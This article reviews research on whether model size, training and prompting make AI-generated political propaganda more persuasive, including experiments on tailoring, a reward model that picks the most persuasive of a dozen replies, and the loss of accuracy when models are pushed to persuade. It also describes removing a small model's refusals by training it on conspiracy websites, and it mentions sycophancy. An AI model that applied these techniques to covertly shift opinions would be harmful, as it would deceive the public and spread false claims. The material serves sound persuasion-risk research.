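# Model Size and Tailored Persuasion in AI-Generated Propaganda

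## What tailored propaganda is and why model size might matter

Propaganda is communication designed to serve the sender's interests by shaping what other people believe or do. It can be true, false or a mixture. Disinformation is narrower, covering only content that the sender knows is false or misleading. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information whatever the intent, which includes a hoax passed on in good faith. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shift the opinions or behaviour of a public. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines these operations by their covertness or deception and deliberately leaves out whether the content is true, so a network of fake accounts that posts only accurate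 news still counts.

Tailoring means fitting the content or style of a message to a known group or person. Suppose a campaign wants a town to vote down a new water-treatment plant. It could send everyone the same generic message: "The plant costs too much and we don't need it. Vote no." Or it could tell pensioners "Your water bill will go up every year. Your pension won't," and parents of young children "Two years of lorries past the school gate, for a plant nobody asked for." The request stays the same, but the reason and tone change. Both of these versions are group tailoring. An example of individual tailoring would be a message about where the outflow pipe will go, written to one angler who has complained online about the river. Tailored messages can be true, but if the campaign made up the bill increases or the lorries, the result would be bespoke disinformation.

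Microtargeting means using data about people to choose which message each of them receives. The word often covers tailoring as well. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, uses it for fitting messages to demographic or psychological profiles. But a campaign can microtarget without tailoring. For example, it could write forty versions of an advert with no audience in mind, then use an algorithm to select which version each person sees.

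### The price of a personal message

For most of the history of mass media, propagandists had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the message to each one. Posters and broadcasts cost little per person but carried the same words to everyone, while someone had to write each tailored letter. The internet removed only part of this constraint. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), older online tools selected and presented content that people had written, while language models generate the content.

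Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts around the 2016 presidential election, gives an idea of what the writing used to cost. Prosecutors alleged that the agency employed hundreds of people on an annual budget of millions of dollars (U.S. Department of Justice, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, press release, 2018). By July 2016, more than 80 of them worked in the unit that dealt with the United States. Some accounts posed as Black Americans and others as conservative activists, and each needed its own voice. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error can be enough to expose such an account.

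The number of versions also grows quickly. Five age bands, two sexes, four regions and three political leanings make 120 audiences. A writer who finishes four articles a day needs 30 working days to produce one for each audience, by which time the news is out of date. A language model can draft all 120 in about an hour.

Drafts are not finished propaganda, though, and someone may have to read them. Goldstein and colleagues put the economics into a small formula. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L_h* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *L_r* the number of machine-written posts a person can review in an hour, *p* the share of those posts that are good enough to use, and *c* the cost of generating one. A human team pays *w/L_h* per post. A team with a model pays (*c* + *w/L_r*)/*p* per usable post, because it has to generate and read 1/*p* drafts on average to find one that works.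 When *c* is small enough to ignore, the model is cheaper if

*L_r / L_h* > 1/*p*.

If one draft in five is usable, the model saves time as long as a person can read five drafts faster than they can write one, which is easy to do.

Model quality affects *p* in this formula. For a short angry comment, even a modest model may produce mostly usable drafts, so a better one saves little. A tailored article can go wrong in more ways. It can misuse slang or appeal to a grievance the audience does not have, and a reviewer from another country may not notice. Cost is therefore at least one reason to expect a more capable model to matter more for tailored text than for generic text. However, the formula covers only production, and a message that is cheap to produce and fits its reader may still fail to persuade them.

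### What "larger" means

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so compute rises with both model size and the amount of data.

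People often call a model "bigger" because it has more parameters or because it took more compute to train, but a model with fewer parameters can take more compute. In the list of models that Goldstein and colleagues compiled in 2022, GPT-NeoX, from the research group EleutherAI, has 20 billion parameters and took about one and a half times as much compute to train as the Korean company Naver's HyperCLOVA, which has 204 billion. Compute is the usual proxy for what models can do, and the research group Epoch AI calls it a useful one. Lawmakers use it too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites the EU AI Act, which places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, roughly 33 times what GPT-3 took.

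Because these numbers span so many orders of magnitude, researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step along the axis multiplies the quantity by ten. A straight line on such a chart is easy to misread. Suppose, purely for illustration, that persuasive effect follows

effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(parameters), with *b* equal to one percentage point.

Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters then adds one point for 9 billion extra parameters. The next point takes another 90 billion, and the one after that another 900 billion. The line stays straight on a logarithmic chart, but each point takes ten times as many extra parameters as the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites forecasts that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, which is only a little more than two tenfold steps on such a chart.

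Models also differ in how they are trained, not only in size. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from a later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and one important kind is preference training. People pick the answer they prefer from each pair, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and the main model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers people like overlap only partly with those that are true and useful, and this mismatch is one possible source of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong.

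This makes the effect of size hard to isolate. A small model that anyone can download and a company's flagship differ in parameter count, training data and post-training, and any of these could explain a difference in persuasiveness. Developers can also transfer abilities from large models to small ones through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. If a small model can learn persuasive writing this way, its own size matters less than the size of the model it learned from.

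### How an experiment measures persuasion

The standard way to measure persuasion is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants either to read the message or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then rates a statement, such as "The town should reject the plant", from 0 (disagree completely) to 100 (agree completely). Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and stubbornness, apart from random variation. A gap between their average ratings that is too large for that variation to explain must come from the message. For example, if the control group averages 50 and the group that read the message averages 55, the persuasive effect is 5 percentage points.

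A five-point average shift may come from every reader moving a little or a few moving a lot, so it does not mean that five people in a hundred changed sides. Some studies instead measure the share of people who agree with a statement. In those studies, a five-point effect does mean a net change of five people in a hundred.

To measure the effect of tailoring, the experiment needs a third group, which reads the generic message. If the generic message brings the average to 55 and the tailored one brings it to 56, the tailored message has a total effect of 6 points, but tailoring contributed only 1 of them. A study that only compares tailored messages with no message cannot separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of the message itself.

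Differences as small as one point are also hard to detect. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* ≈ 16 × *s*² / *d*²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread. With *s* at 25 points, a plausible figure for a divisive issue, a five-point effect takes about 400 people per group and a one-point difference takes about 10,000. A trial with 500 people per group that reports no significant benefit from tailoring may never have had much chance of finding a benefit of that size.

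Noels and colleagues separate direct outcomes, such as a change in attitude or behaviour, from proxies, such as ratings of how persuasive a text seems. Proxies are easier to collect, but a reader can find a text persuasive without changing their opinion.

### The worry as researchers first put it

In May 2021, Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, the first detailed study of GPT-3 as a tool for disinformation. The model was not yet open to the public, and OpenAI gave the team free access. They tested it on six tasks, two of which involve tailoring: "narrative wedging", which aims messages at members of a demographic group to prompt an action or deepen a division, and "narrative persuasion", which in some cases fits a message to the reader's political affiliation. They concluded that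 GPT-3 would not replace all the humans in an operation, but could help them produce messages of moderate to high quality at a much greater scale. They called a flood of automated deception a matter of "plausibility—but not inevitability", and considered their results a low estimate of what such systems could do. Buchanan told Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) that GPT-3's real power was its ability to scale. "Scale" here means the volume of output, which is easy to confuse with the size of the model.

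In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues suggested that within a few years propagandists might use demographic information to generate articles strongly tailored to each reader, with an original article for every combination of traits, something "infeasible for human writers". They also wrote that if an ability such as persuading someone over a long dialogue is a side effect of making models larger, then many ordinary AI projects carry a risk of misuse, whatever their creators intend.

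Goldstein and colleagues did not intend these projections as explicit forecasts. They were confident that language models would be useful for influence operations but much less sure how. They wrote that the value of tailored articles would depend on how persuasive machine-written text is, and on how much more persuasive a highly tailored text is than one or a few articles by human writers. They also saw reasons why larger models might not matter much. Propagandists could adapt a smaller model to the job. And if most operations depend on large numbers of short posts, which models could already write convincingly in 2022, propagandists would have little reason to pay for a better model. Jones and Bergen suggest more generally that language models may not improve on the best human messages, because people have long refined persuasion in advertising and politics. The effects may also cancel out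 if both sides of a dispute use the models.

### The claims inside the worry

The idea that larger models will make tailored propaganda more dangerous bundles together several claims:

1. A larger model writes more persuasive arguments, even when every reader gets the same text.
2. A larger model is better at working out who a reader is and what that reader thinks.
3. A larger model that has a description of its audience writes text that fits that audience better.
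4. Text that fits its reader changes more minds than a good generic message does.
5. Preference training makes models agreeable, and an agreeable model that knows its reader will slant its answers towards that reader's views.
6. People who run influence operations can put these abilities to use and reach a real public with them.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. If the first holds and the fourth fails, larger models write more persuasive propaganda, but one strong message would work for everyone and data about individuals would add nothing. If the fourth holds while the second and third fail, tailoring works and a small model is good enough for it, so limiting the largest models would be a poor defence. Even if the second and third both hold, a model might understand its audience perfectly and write in exactly the right register without changing anyone's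 mind.

The fifth claim fits least well with the others, because propaganda tries to change what people believe, and a model that agrees with its reader leaves those beliefs in place. An operator could find this useful for hardening existing beliefs, but would have to train or instruct the model not to agree with readers in order to convert opponents.

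## Model size and the persuasiveness of a single written message

The claim that larger models write more persuasive arguments is the simplest of these to test, because every reader can get the same text. In April 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an early test, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and then rated it again. Anthropic compared a compact class of models with a more powerful one, and in both classes each new generation was more persuasive than the last. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the five models, did about as well as human writers. Anthropic described a general trend: "as models get larger and more capable, they become more persuasive". But successive generations also differ in training data and post-training, so the trend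 may not be due to size.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment to isolate the effect of model size. They published the results as a preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), and in the journal PNAS as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). The data and the main estimate are the same in both, but the journal version has more analysis and more cautious conclusions.

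### The experiment

The team tested 22 open-weight models from five families (Pythia, Qwen-1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Models in one family mostly share a design and similar training text, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of size. Models that have only been pretrained follow instructions poorly, so the team post-trained all 22 on the same 10,000 instructions, each paired with a good answer. The instructions covered many subjects, and none of the training was aimed at persuasion. In a pilot with 2,325 people, a Llama-2 model trained this way was about as persuasive as the version post-trained by its developer, Meta. The team also included two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, as their developers supplied them.

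Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten positions in US politics, for a total of 720. The positions included requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), abolishing the electoral college and tightening border restrictions. The team prompted the models to argue for each position without giving any information about the reader, so every message was generic. For comparison, they used ten messages by human researchers, one per issue, that had proved persuasive in an earlier experiment.

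In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part. The team randomly assigned each person one issue. Three quarters read one AI-written message about it, 5% read the human-written message, and 20% read nothing, as a control group. Everyone then answered four questions about the position on a scale from 0 to 100. The team estimated the effect of each message against the control group, then tested how those effects changed with the natural logarithm of the model's parameter count.

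### What ten times the parameters buys

A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.77 percentage points towards its position. Each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of the parameter count went with a further 1.26 points. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.65 to 1.87. One unit on this scale means multiplying the number of parameters by about 2.72, so the expected gain from replacing a model of size *N₁* with one of size *N₂* is

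gain = 1.26 × ln(*N₂* / *N₁*).

For a model ten times larger, this gives 1.26 × ln 10, or about 2.9 points (confidence interval 1.5 to 4.3). Doubling the size adds about 0.9 points.

Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion therefore adds 2.9 points. Going from 70 billion to 700 billion adds another 2.9 but takes ten times as many extra parameters, which is what Hackenburg and colleagues mean by sharply diminishing returns. Still, 2.9 points is half the average effect of a message, so the gain is not trivial for an organisation that can afford a model ten times larger.

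They also compared individual models. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude-3-Opus, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages. The first result is weak evidence that the two models are equally persuasive. Under the assignment rules, about 350 people read messages from Qwen1.5-7B and about 2,400 read messages from Claude-3-Opus. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the comparison had a four-in-five chance of detecting a 4-point difference and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The fitted line predicts a gap of 4.7 points between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion, the size the team assumed for Claude-3-Opus. The trend across all 24 models is better evidence than any comparison of two models.

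The gain from size also varied a lot between issues. Its standard deviation across the ten issues was 0.87, compared with a mean of 1.26. A tenfold larger model would gain 4.9 points on an issue one standard deviation above the mean, but only 0.9 on an issue one standard deviation below it. Size helped little on affirmative action, where messages moved people relatively little, and helped more on privatising veterans' healthcare, where messages had much larger effects.

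Individual messages varied even more, with an estimated standard deviation of 3.42 points in their effects after allowing for issue, model and size. If that variation follows a bell curve, the best of three messages should beat the average by about 2.9 points, the same gain as from a tenfold larger model. Testing a few drafts from a modest model could therefore help an operator as much as switching to a far larger one, but the operator would have to test them on real readers to know which was best, and part of the spread probably comes from botched messages by weak models.

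### Why the small models did worse

Hackenburg and colleagues examined message features that might plausibly make larger models more persuasive. They measured emotional and moral language, length, amount of information, vocabulary and reading difficulty, and none of these significantly predicted how persuasive a model was.

The one feature that did was "task completion", a much more basic measure. The team scored each message from 0 to 3, with one point each for mostly correct spelling and grammar, staying on the assigned issue, and arguing for the assigned side. Two authors scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4's judgements matched theirs 96% of the time, so the team used it to score the whole set. Models averaging 2 or less had an estimated persuasive effect of zero. Between 2.5 and 3, persuasiveness rose steeply with the score.

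Small models, including Pythia-70M, the smallest, often wrote incoherent and off-topic messages. These failures could make larger models appear more persuasive even if their competent messages were no better than those of small models. If every competent message moved readers by 8 points and every garbled one had no effect, a model that wrote competently half the time would average 4 points, and one that always did so would average 8.

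When the team adjusted for task completion, the relation between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus already had the maximum task completion score. If larger models persuade better only because they complete the task more reliably, making the best models even larger should add very little persuasiveness.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the size effect. The team preregistered the main analysis, committing to it publicly before seeing the results, but did not preregister this one. They also could not assign task completion at random. Larger models are better at many things at once, so the task completion score may stand in for some other skill that nobody measured. The score separates a garbled message from a competent one, but a competent message and a brilliant one both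 get 3 out of 3, so a model with a perfect score may still have room to argue better.

The published version reflects some of this doubt. The preprint says task completion appears to "account for" the advantage of larger models, while the journal article calls it a "potential mediator" and warns against strong conclusions. A public summary by Bocconi University, where one of the authors works, left out most of this caution and attributed the advantage simply to legible, on-target writing.

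### How firm the ceiling is

A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, although the preprint described an "imminent ceiling" on how much larger models could add to the persuasiveness of a single message. The main fitted line rises 2.9 points when extended from the assumed size of the two commercial models to 3 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase, and 5.8 points when extended to 30 trillion.

The case for a ceiling depends not only on task completion but also on which curve fits the data best. For the journal version, Hackenburg and colleagues tried several other curves, again without preregistering the comparison. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens at the top. It implies a gain of less than 1 point at 3 trillion parameters and about 1.25 points at 30 trillion. A power law, which keeps rising, would imply a gain of perhaps 5 points. The team notes that the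 difference between 1 point and 5 can be highly consequential in an election.

Within the range of sizes tested, these curves are hard to tell apart. The team left out one model at a time and used the rest to predict the average opinion of people who read the omitted model's messages. The average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. The log-logistic curve has a clearer lead on another standard measure of fit. It is the best guess available from these data, but a weak basis for forecasts about models ten or a hundred times larger.

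The top of the curve also depends on just two models, whose developers have not disclosed their sizes. The team deliberately assumed a low figure of 300 billion parameters, while unconfirmed reports suggest about 1.7 trillion. A higher figure would strengthen the case for diminishing returns, because the same persuasiveness would have taken more parameters. Post-training is a more serious problem, because the developers post-trained these two models themselves, while the team gave the other 22 the same post-training. If the developers' training made the two models' political writing blander, the curve would flatten for reasons unrelated to size. The team considers this unlikely because both models complied with every request and because weakening persuasion would probably also damage a model's creative writing and argumentation.

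Another limit is that the most advanced models in the experiment date from 2024, as Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They found that newer models outperform real campaign adverts, but they tested these in conversation, so their results do not extend the curve for single messages.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated tests, including tests of written messages, on fifteen models ranging from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5.1. The tests ranked the models very differently, with an average agreement of 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Generally capable models did better on most tests of open, reasoned persuasion, but two of the three tests of manipulation showed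 no such pattern. One reason for the disagreement is that the more capable models often refused manipulative tasks, and refusals counted as failures. The most capable model may therefore not be the most useful to a propagandist. These tests are weak evidence of how much real readers would be persuaded, because other models or scoring programs stood in for the readers. When Anthropic tried something similar in 2024, the automated scores did not match human judgements well.

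### Training a small model to persuade

The highest level of persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for a single message was about 12 points on average across issues. They did not train any of their models to persuade, and they acknowledge that such training could raise this ceiling. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that small models with targeted training surpassed models 13 to 100 times larger, though mainly on automated tests. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the gains from post-training may also exceed those from scale in dialogue.

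Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested how such training affects a model's persuasiveness to human readers. They took a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, altered to refuse less, and trained it on conspiracy websites, which stopped its remaining refusals to write persuasive text. They then trained one version further on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. In the experiment, 835 Americans read either neutral texts or texts from one of the models on ten political issues. The version with the extra training shifted attitudes by 0.178 on the study's scale, against 0.103 for the version without it, a small to moderate difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Another stage of training, which rewarded more persuasive arguments over less persuasive ones, had no measurable further effect.

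GPT-4 moved readers no more than the neutral text did (0.055 against 0.056). A small model with the right training easily beat a much larger one in this study, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote some of the most persuasive messages in the earlier experiment, so something about the texts or the set-up may have held GPT-4 back. The team did not preregister the study. All the model-written texts used the reader's profile, so the result does not show how persuasive a generic argument would be. It does suggest that parameter count is a poor guide to how persuasive a determined operator could make a small model.

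The larger experiment has the opposite limitation, because none of its 720 messages used any information about the reader. Retired Republicans and students who vote Democrat received the same case for Medicaid work requirements. The experiment therefore tested the strength of arguments but not the effect of tailoring them. A model with a perfect score for task completion may still be able to improve a lot at tailoring messages to readers.

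## Model size, training and prompting in persuasive conversation

In a conversation, unlike a single written message, people can object or ask questions and the model can respond. This might give larger models more of an advantage, because the model has to follow what someone says, recall relevant facts and deal with unexpected objections. Kobi Hackenburg and Ben Tappin, who both worked on the single-message experiment, led a much larger study of such conversations with colleagues at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The journal *Science* published it in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

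### Three experiments with 19 models

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They report 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so the number of different people is 42,357. The 19 models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced models of early 2025. The models argued for a total of 707 political positions.

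Each participant rated one position on three scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with a model for two to ten turns and rated the position again. The model had instructions to persuade them without saying so. Most people in the control groups chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats and dogs. Participants could leave after two turns and still get paid, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

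Conversations persuaded people more than single messages did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers 6.9 points, and the conversation moved people 3.6 points more.

The team also contacted participants from the first experiment a month later. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, which they present as evidence of durable change. In their supplementary results, however, the effect of the written message lasted at least as well. On the ten issues where they tested both, the effect of conversation fell from 8.8 points to 3.2 and the effect of the message fell from 6.1 to 3.0, so conversation lost almost all of its advantage. The one-month estimate for the message is imprecise (from 1.5 to 4.5 points), but the gap narrowed by a statistically significant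 amount. If the same holds for other models, conversation may offer little extra to an operator who wants opinions to stay changed.

### The return on compute

To isolate the effect of size, the team started with ten open-weight models that had only been pretrained, then post-trained each on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.25). Across all the models without persuasion training, including those that companies had post-trained, the increase was 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13).

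The companies' own models showed no reliable trend with size. The estimate was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which includes both a small decline and a gain as large as in the uniform group. Undisclosed differences in post-training could easily hide an effect of size.

These slopes are per tenfold increase in compute, while the single-message slope of 2.9 points is per tenfold increase in parameters, so comparing them directly cannot show whether size matters more in conversation than in writing. If a developer increases parameters tenfold and leaves the data unchanged, compute also rises tenfold, and the overall line predicts a gain of 1.6 points. If the developer also increases the data tenfold, compute rises a hundredfold and the predicted gain is 3.2 points.

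Results from the uniform group also suggest that returns shrink even on a logarithmic scale. Qwen1.5-0.5B moved people 1.2 points. Qwen1.5-32B, with about 100 times the compute, moved them 7.4 points, and Llama3.1-405B, with almost 50 times more again, moved them 8.7. A flexible curve predicted these models' results somewhat better than a straight line, but not by enough for the team to abandon the line. The pattern resembles the one for written messages, where the smallest models did badly partly because they often failed to write coherently.

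### Two versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, the largest difference that the team attributes to a company's own post-training. The team assumes that the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, although OpenAI has not published the details.

The overall line gives a way to express this gap as compute. If each tenfold increase adds 1.59 points, a gain of 3.50 points takes

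10^(3.50/1.59) ≈ 160

times as much compute. This is a rough equivalence. Using the ends of the slope's confidence interval gives anything from 44 to about 1,900. The slope from the uniform models gives 82. The 3.50 points also include conversations in which a second model helped choose the replies. Without them the gap is 3.15 points, equivalent to about 96 times the compute. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the research, describes the gap as larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. That is true of the 3.50-point figure, but the 3.15-point figure falls just short.

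The March version also moved people more (11.8 points) than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which both probably took far more compute to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5 at more than five times the training compute of GPT-4o, and Grok-3 at about twelve times. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, so they could not tell which part of the training made the difference.

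### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The team also trained models specifically to persuade, first by having them imitate persuasive conversations. To find these, they predicted each participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and their background, and picked the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. Training open-weight models on about 9,300 of these conversations added only 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

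The second method used a reward model. Reward models usually predict which answer people will prefer, but this one predicted how far a conversation would change someone's mind. It worked as follows:

1. The team collected 56,283 conversations in which a model had tried to persuade someone, along with the resulting change in opinion.
2. They cut these conversations off at different points and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict the eventual change from the part it could see.
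3. In each new conversation, whenever the participant wrote something, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored the replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

The persuading model itself does not change in this process. The gain comes entirely from selection. Suppose the true effects of the 12 candidates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of *r* with those effects. The chosen reply will then beat the average candidate by about

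1.63 × *r* × σ.

Selection therefore works best when the scorer is accurate and the candidates differ a lot. Generating more candidates helps less. Using 20, as the team did in the third experiment, raises the multiplier only from 1.63 to 1.87.

Selection raised the effect of Llama3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, from 5.9 points to 9.0, and that of Llama3.1-405B, which is 50 times larger, from 7.6 points to 9.8. This cut the larger model's lead by more than half, from 1.7 points to 0.8. With selection, the smaller model was about level with the August version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 without selection in the same experiment.

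Companies' own models gained much less, 0.63 points on average. The team suggests that these models write more consistent replies (a smaller σ in the formula above), which gives the reward model less variation to choose from.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* concludes that people with limited computing resources could use these techniques to build highly persuasive systems. The experiment supports this only in part, because its small model depended on a much larger one. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the replies, but a tuned version of GPT-4o had to score at least a dozen of them at every turn. This scorer also ran on OpenAI's service, whereas a covert operator would want an open-weight model mainly to avoid the developer's supervision. The conversations used to train the scorer, at nine minutes each, took more than 8,000 hours of other people's time. A small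 scorer might work nearly as well, but the team did not test one.

However, selection may be able to achieve more than 9.0 points with a small model. All the candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy, and the team expects that choosing among replies with different strategies would work better.

### Knowing the person in advance

The team gave the system information about roughly half of the participants, chosen at random. They tried three ways of tailoring messages to individuals. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In the second, the team trained models on conversations that included this information along with traits such as age, education and party. In the third, the reward model used the same kinds of information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

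On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, an increase of about 5%. The highest of the separate estimates for different methods, models and experiments was 0.94 points, for Llama models that had both forms of persuasion training. Several were close to zero. The study could detect an effect this small because it had tens of thousands of conversations.

A model without a profile could still learn about people during the conversation, however. If someone wrote that they were worried about their rent, it could talk about rent. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the added benefit of knowing something about a person in advance. A generic written message cannot adapt to its reader, so tailoring might add more to a written message than it did to these conversations.

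### Facts and figures

The model's instructions affected persuasion more than a profile of the participant did. The team compared seven persuasion strategies with a basic prompt, an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most successful strategy was the information prompt, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Telling stories and appealing to what other people think made no difference on average.

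Two strategies did worse than the basic prompt, and both involve a kind of tailoring. Moral reframing, which connects the argument to the listener's values, did 0.8 points worse. Deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views, did 1.5 points worse. Both come from research on persuasion between people and may suit human canvassers better than chatbots. A conversation of about seven turns also leaves little time for listening first.

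To find out why the information prompt worked, the team had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The team estimates that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among companies' own models.

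They also used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. The table gives the results for the four models in the third experiment.

| Model | Prompt | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Information | 10.4 | 10.9 | 84% |
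| | All others | 8.5 | 2.9 | 90% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Information | 15.4 | 27.8 | 62% |
| | All others | 11.8 | 9.4 | 78% |
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 15.5 | 22.3 | 72% |
| | All others | 10.5 | 8.3 | 82% |
| Grok-3 | Information | 11.8 | 35.3 | 45% |
| | All others | 9.0 | 13.0 | 73% |

Every model made more claims and persuaded more people with the information prompt, but the number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness. Grok-3 made the most claims with either kind of prompt but was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. In the same experiment, the prompt about what other people think produced about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic prompt, but was 0.9 points less persuasive. Which facts a model includes and how it uses them probably also matter.

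The team randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change a model's tone, the order of its arguments or the length of its replies, and any of these could account for part of the 0.30 points per claim. The team found the same patterns when they replaced the claim count with participants' ratings of how much they had learned, which makes it less likely that the result comes from how GPT-4o counts claims.

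### The cost in accuracy

Overall, 81% of the 466,769 claims were accurate by the team's measure. Among models with the same post-training, larger models were more accurate. For Qwen1.5-0.5B, 40% of claims were accurate, compared with 74% for Llama3.1-405B. Among these models, persuasiveness increased along with accuracy.

The other ways of increasing persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. As the table shows, the information prompt made every model less accurate. Reward-model selection reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Without reward-model selection, the March version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the August version. Imitation training increased accuracy by 4.9 points but produced no significant gain in persuasion.

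A model assigned these accuracy scores, which had a correlation of 0.84 with ratings from two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. However, all of those messages came from the August version of GPT-4o, which made few claims and was usually right. The check is less informative about Grok-3, which made 35 claims per conversation. Comparing scores between experiments is also risky, since GPT-4.5 scored 70% in the second experiment and 81% in the third.

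Persuasive models might be less accurate because false claims persuade better, or because a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. To try to separate these explanations, the team told Llama3.1-405B to use fabricated information in some conversations. The share of inaccurate claims rose. The persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant (−1.74 to 0.28).

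This test of deliberate fabrication was quite weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, and about 73% of the model's claims were still accurate. The result suggests that an operator gains almost nothing by telling this model to lie, but it doesn't suggest that well-made false evidence would fail to persuade. In the team's other analysis, which held the total number of claims constant, conditions with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were significantly less so.

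AISI hypothesizes that a model pushed to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker ones instead. This would explain why accuracy falls as the number of claims rises, even though the false claims themselves do not increase persuasion.

Finally, the team estimated the effect of using every method at once. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, training and tailoring was predicted to be the most persuasive. These moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The selected conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation. A campaign that asks a model only to be persuasive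 could therefore spread a lot of false information even if nobody intended to lie.

### Newer models and a less reliable prompt

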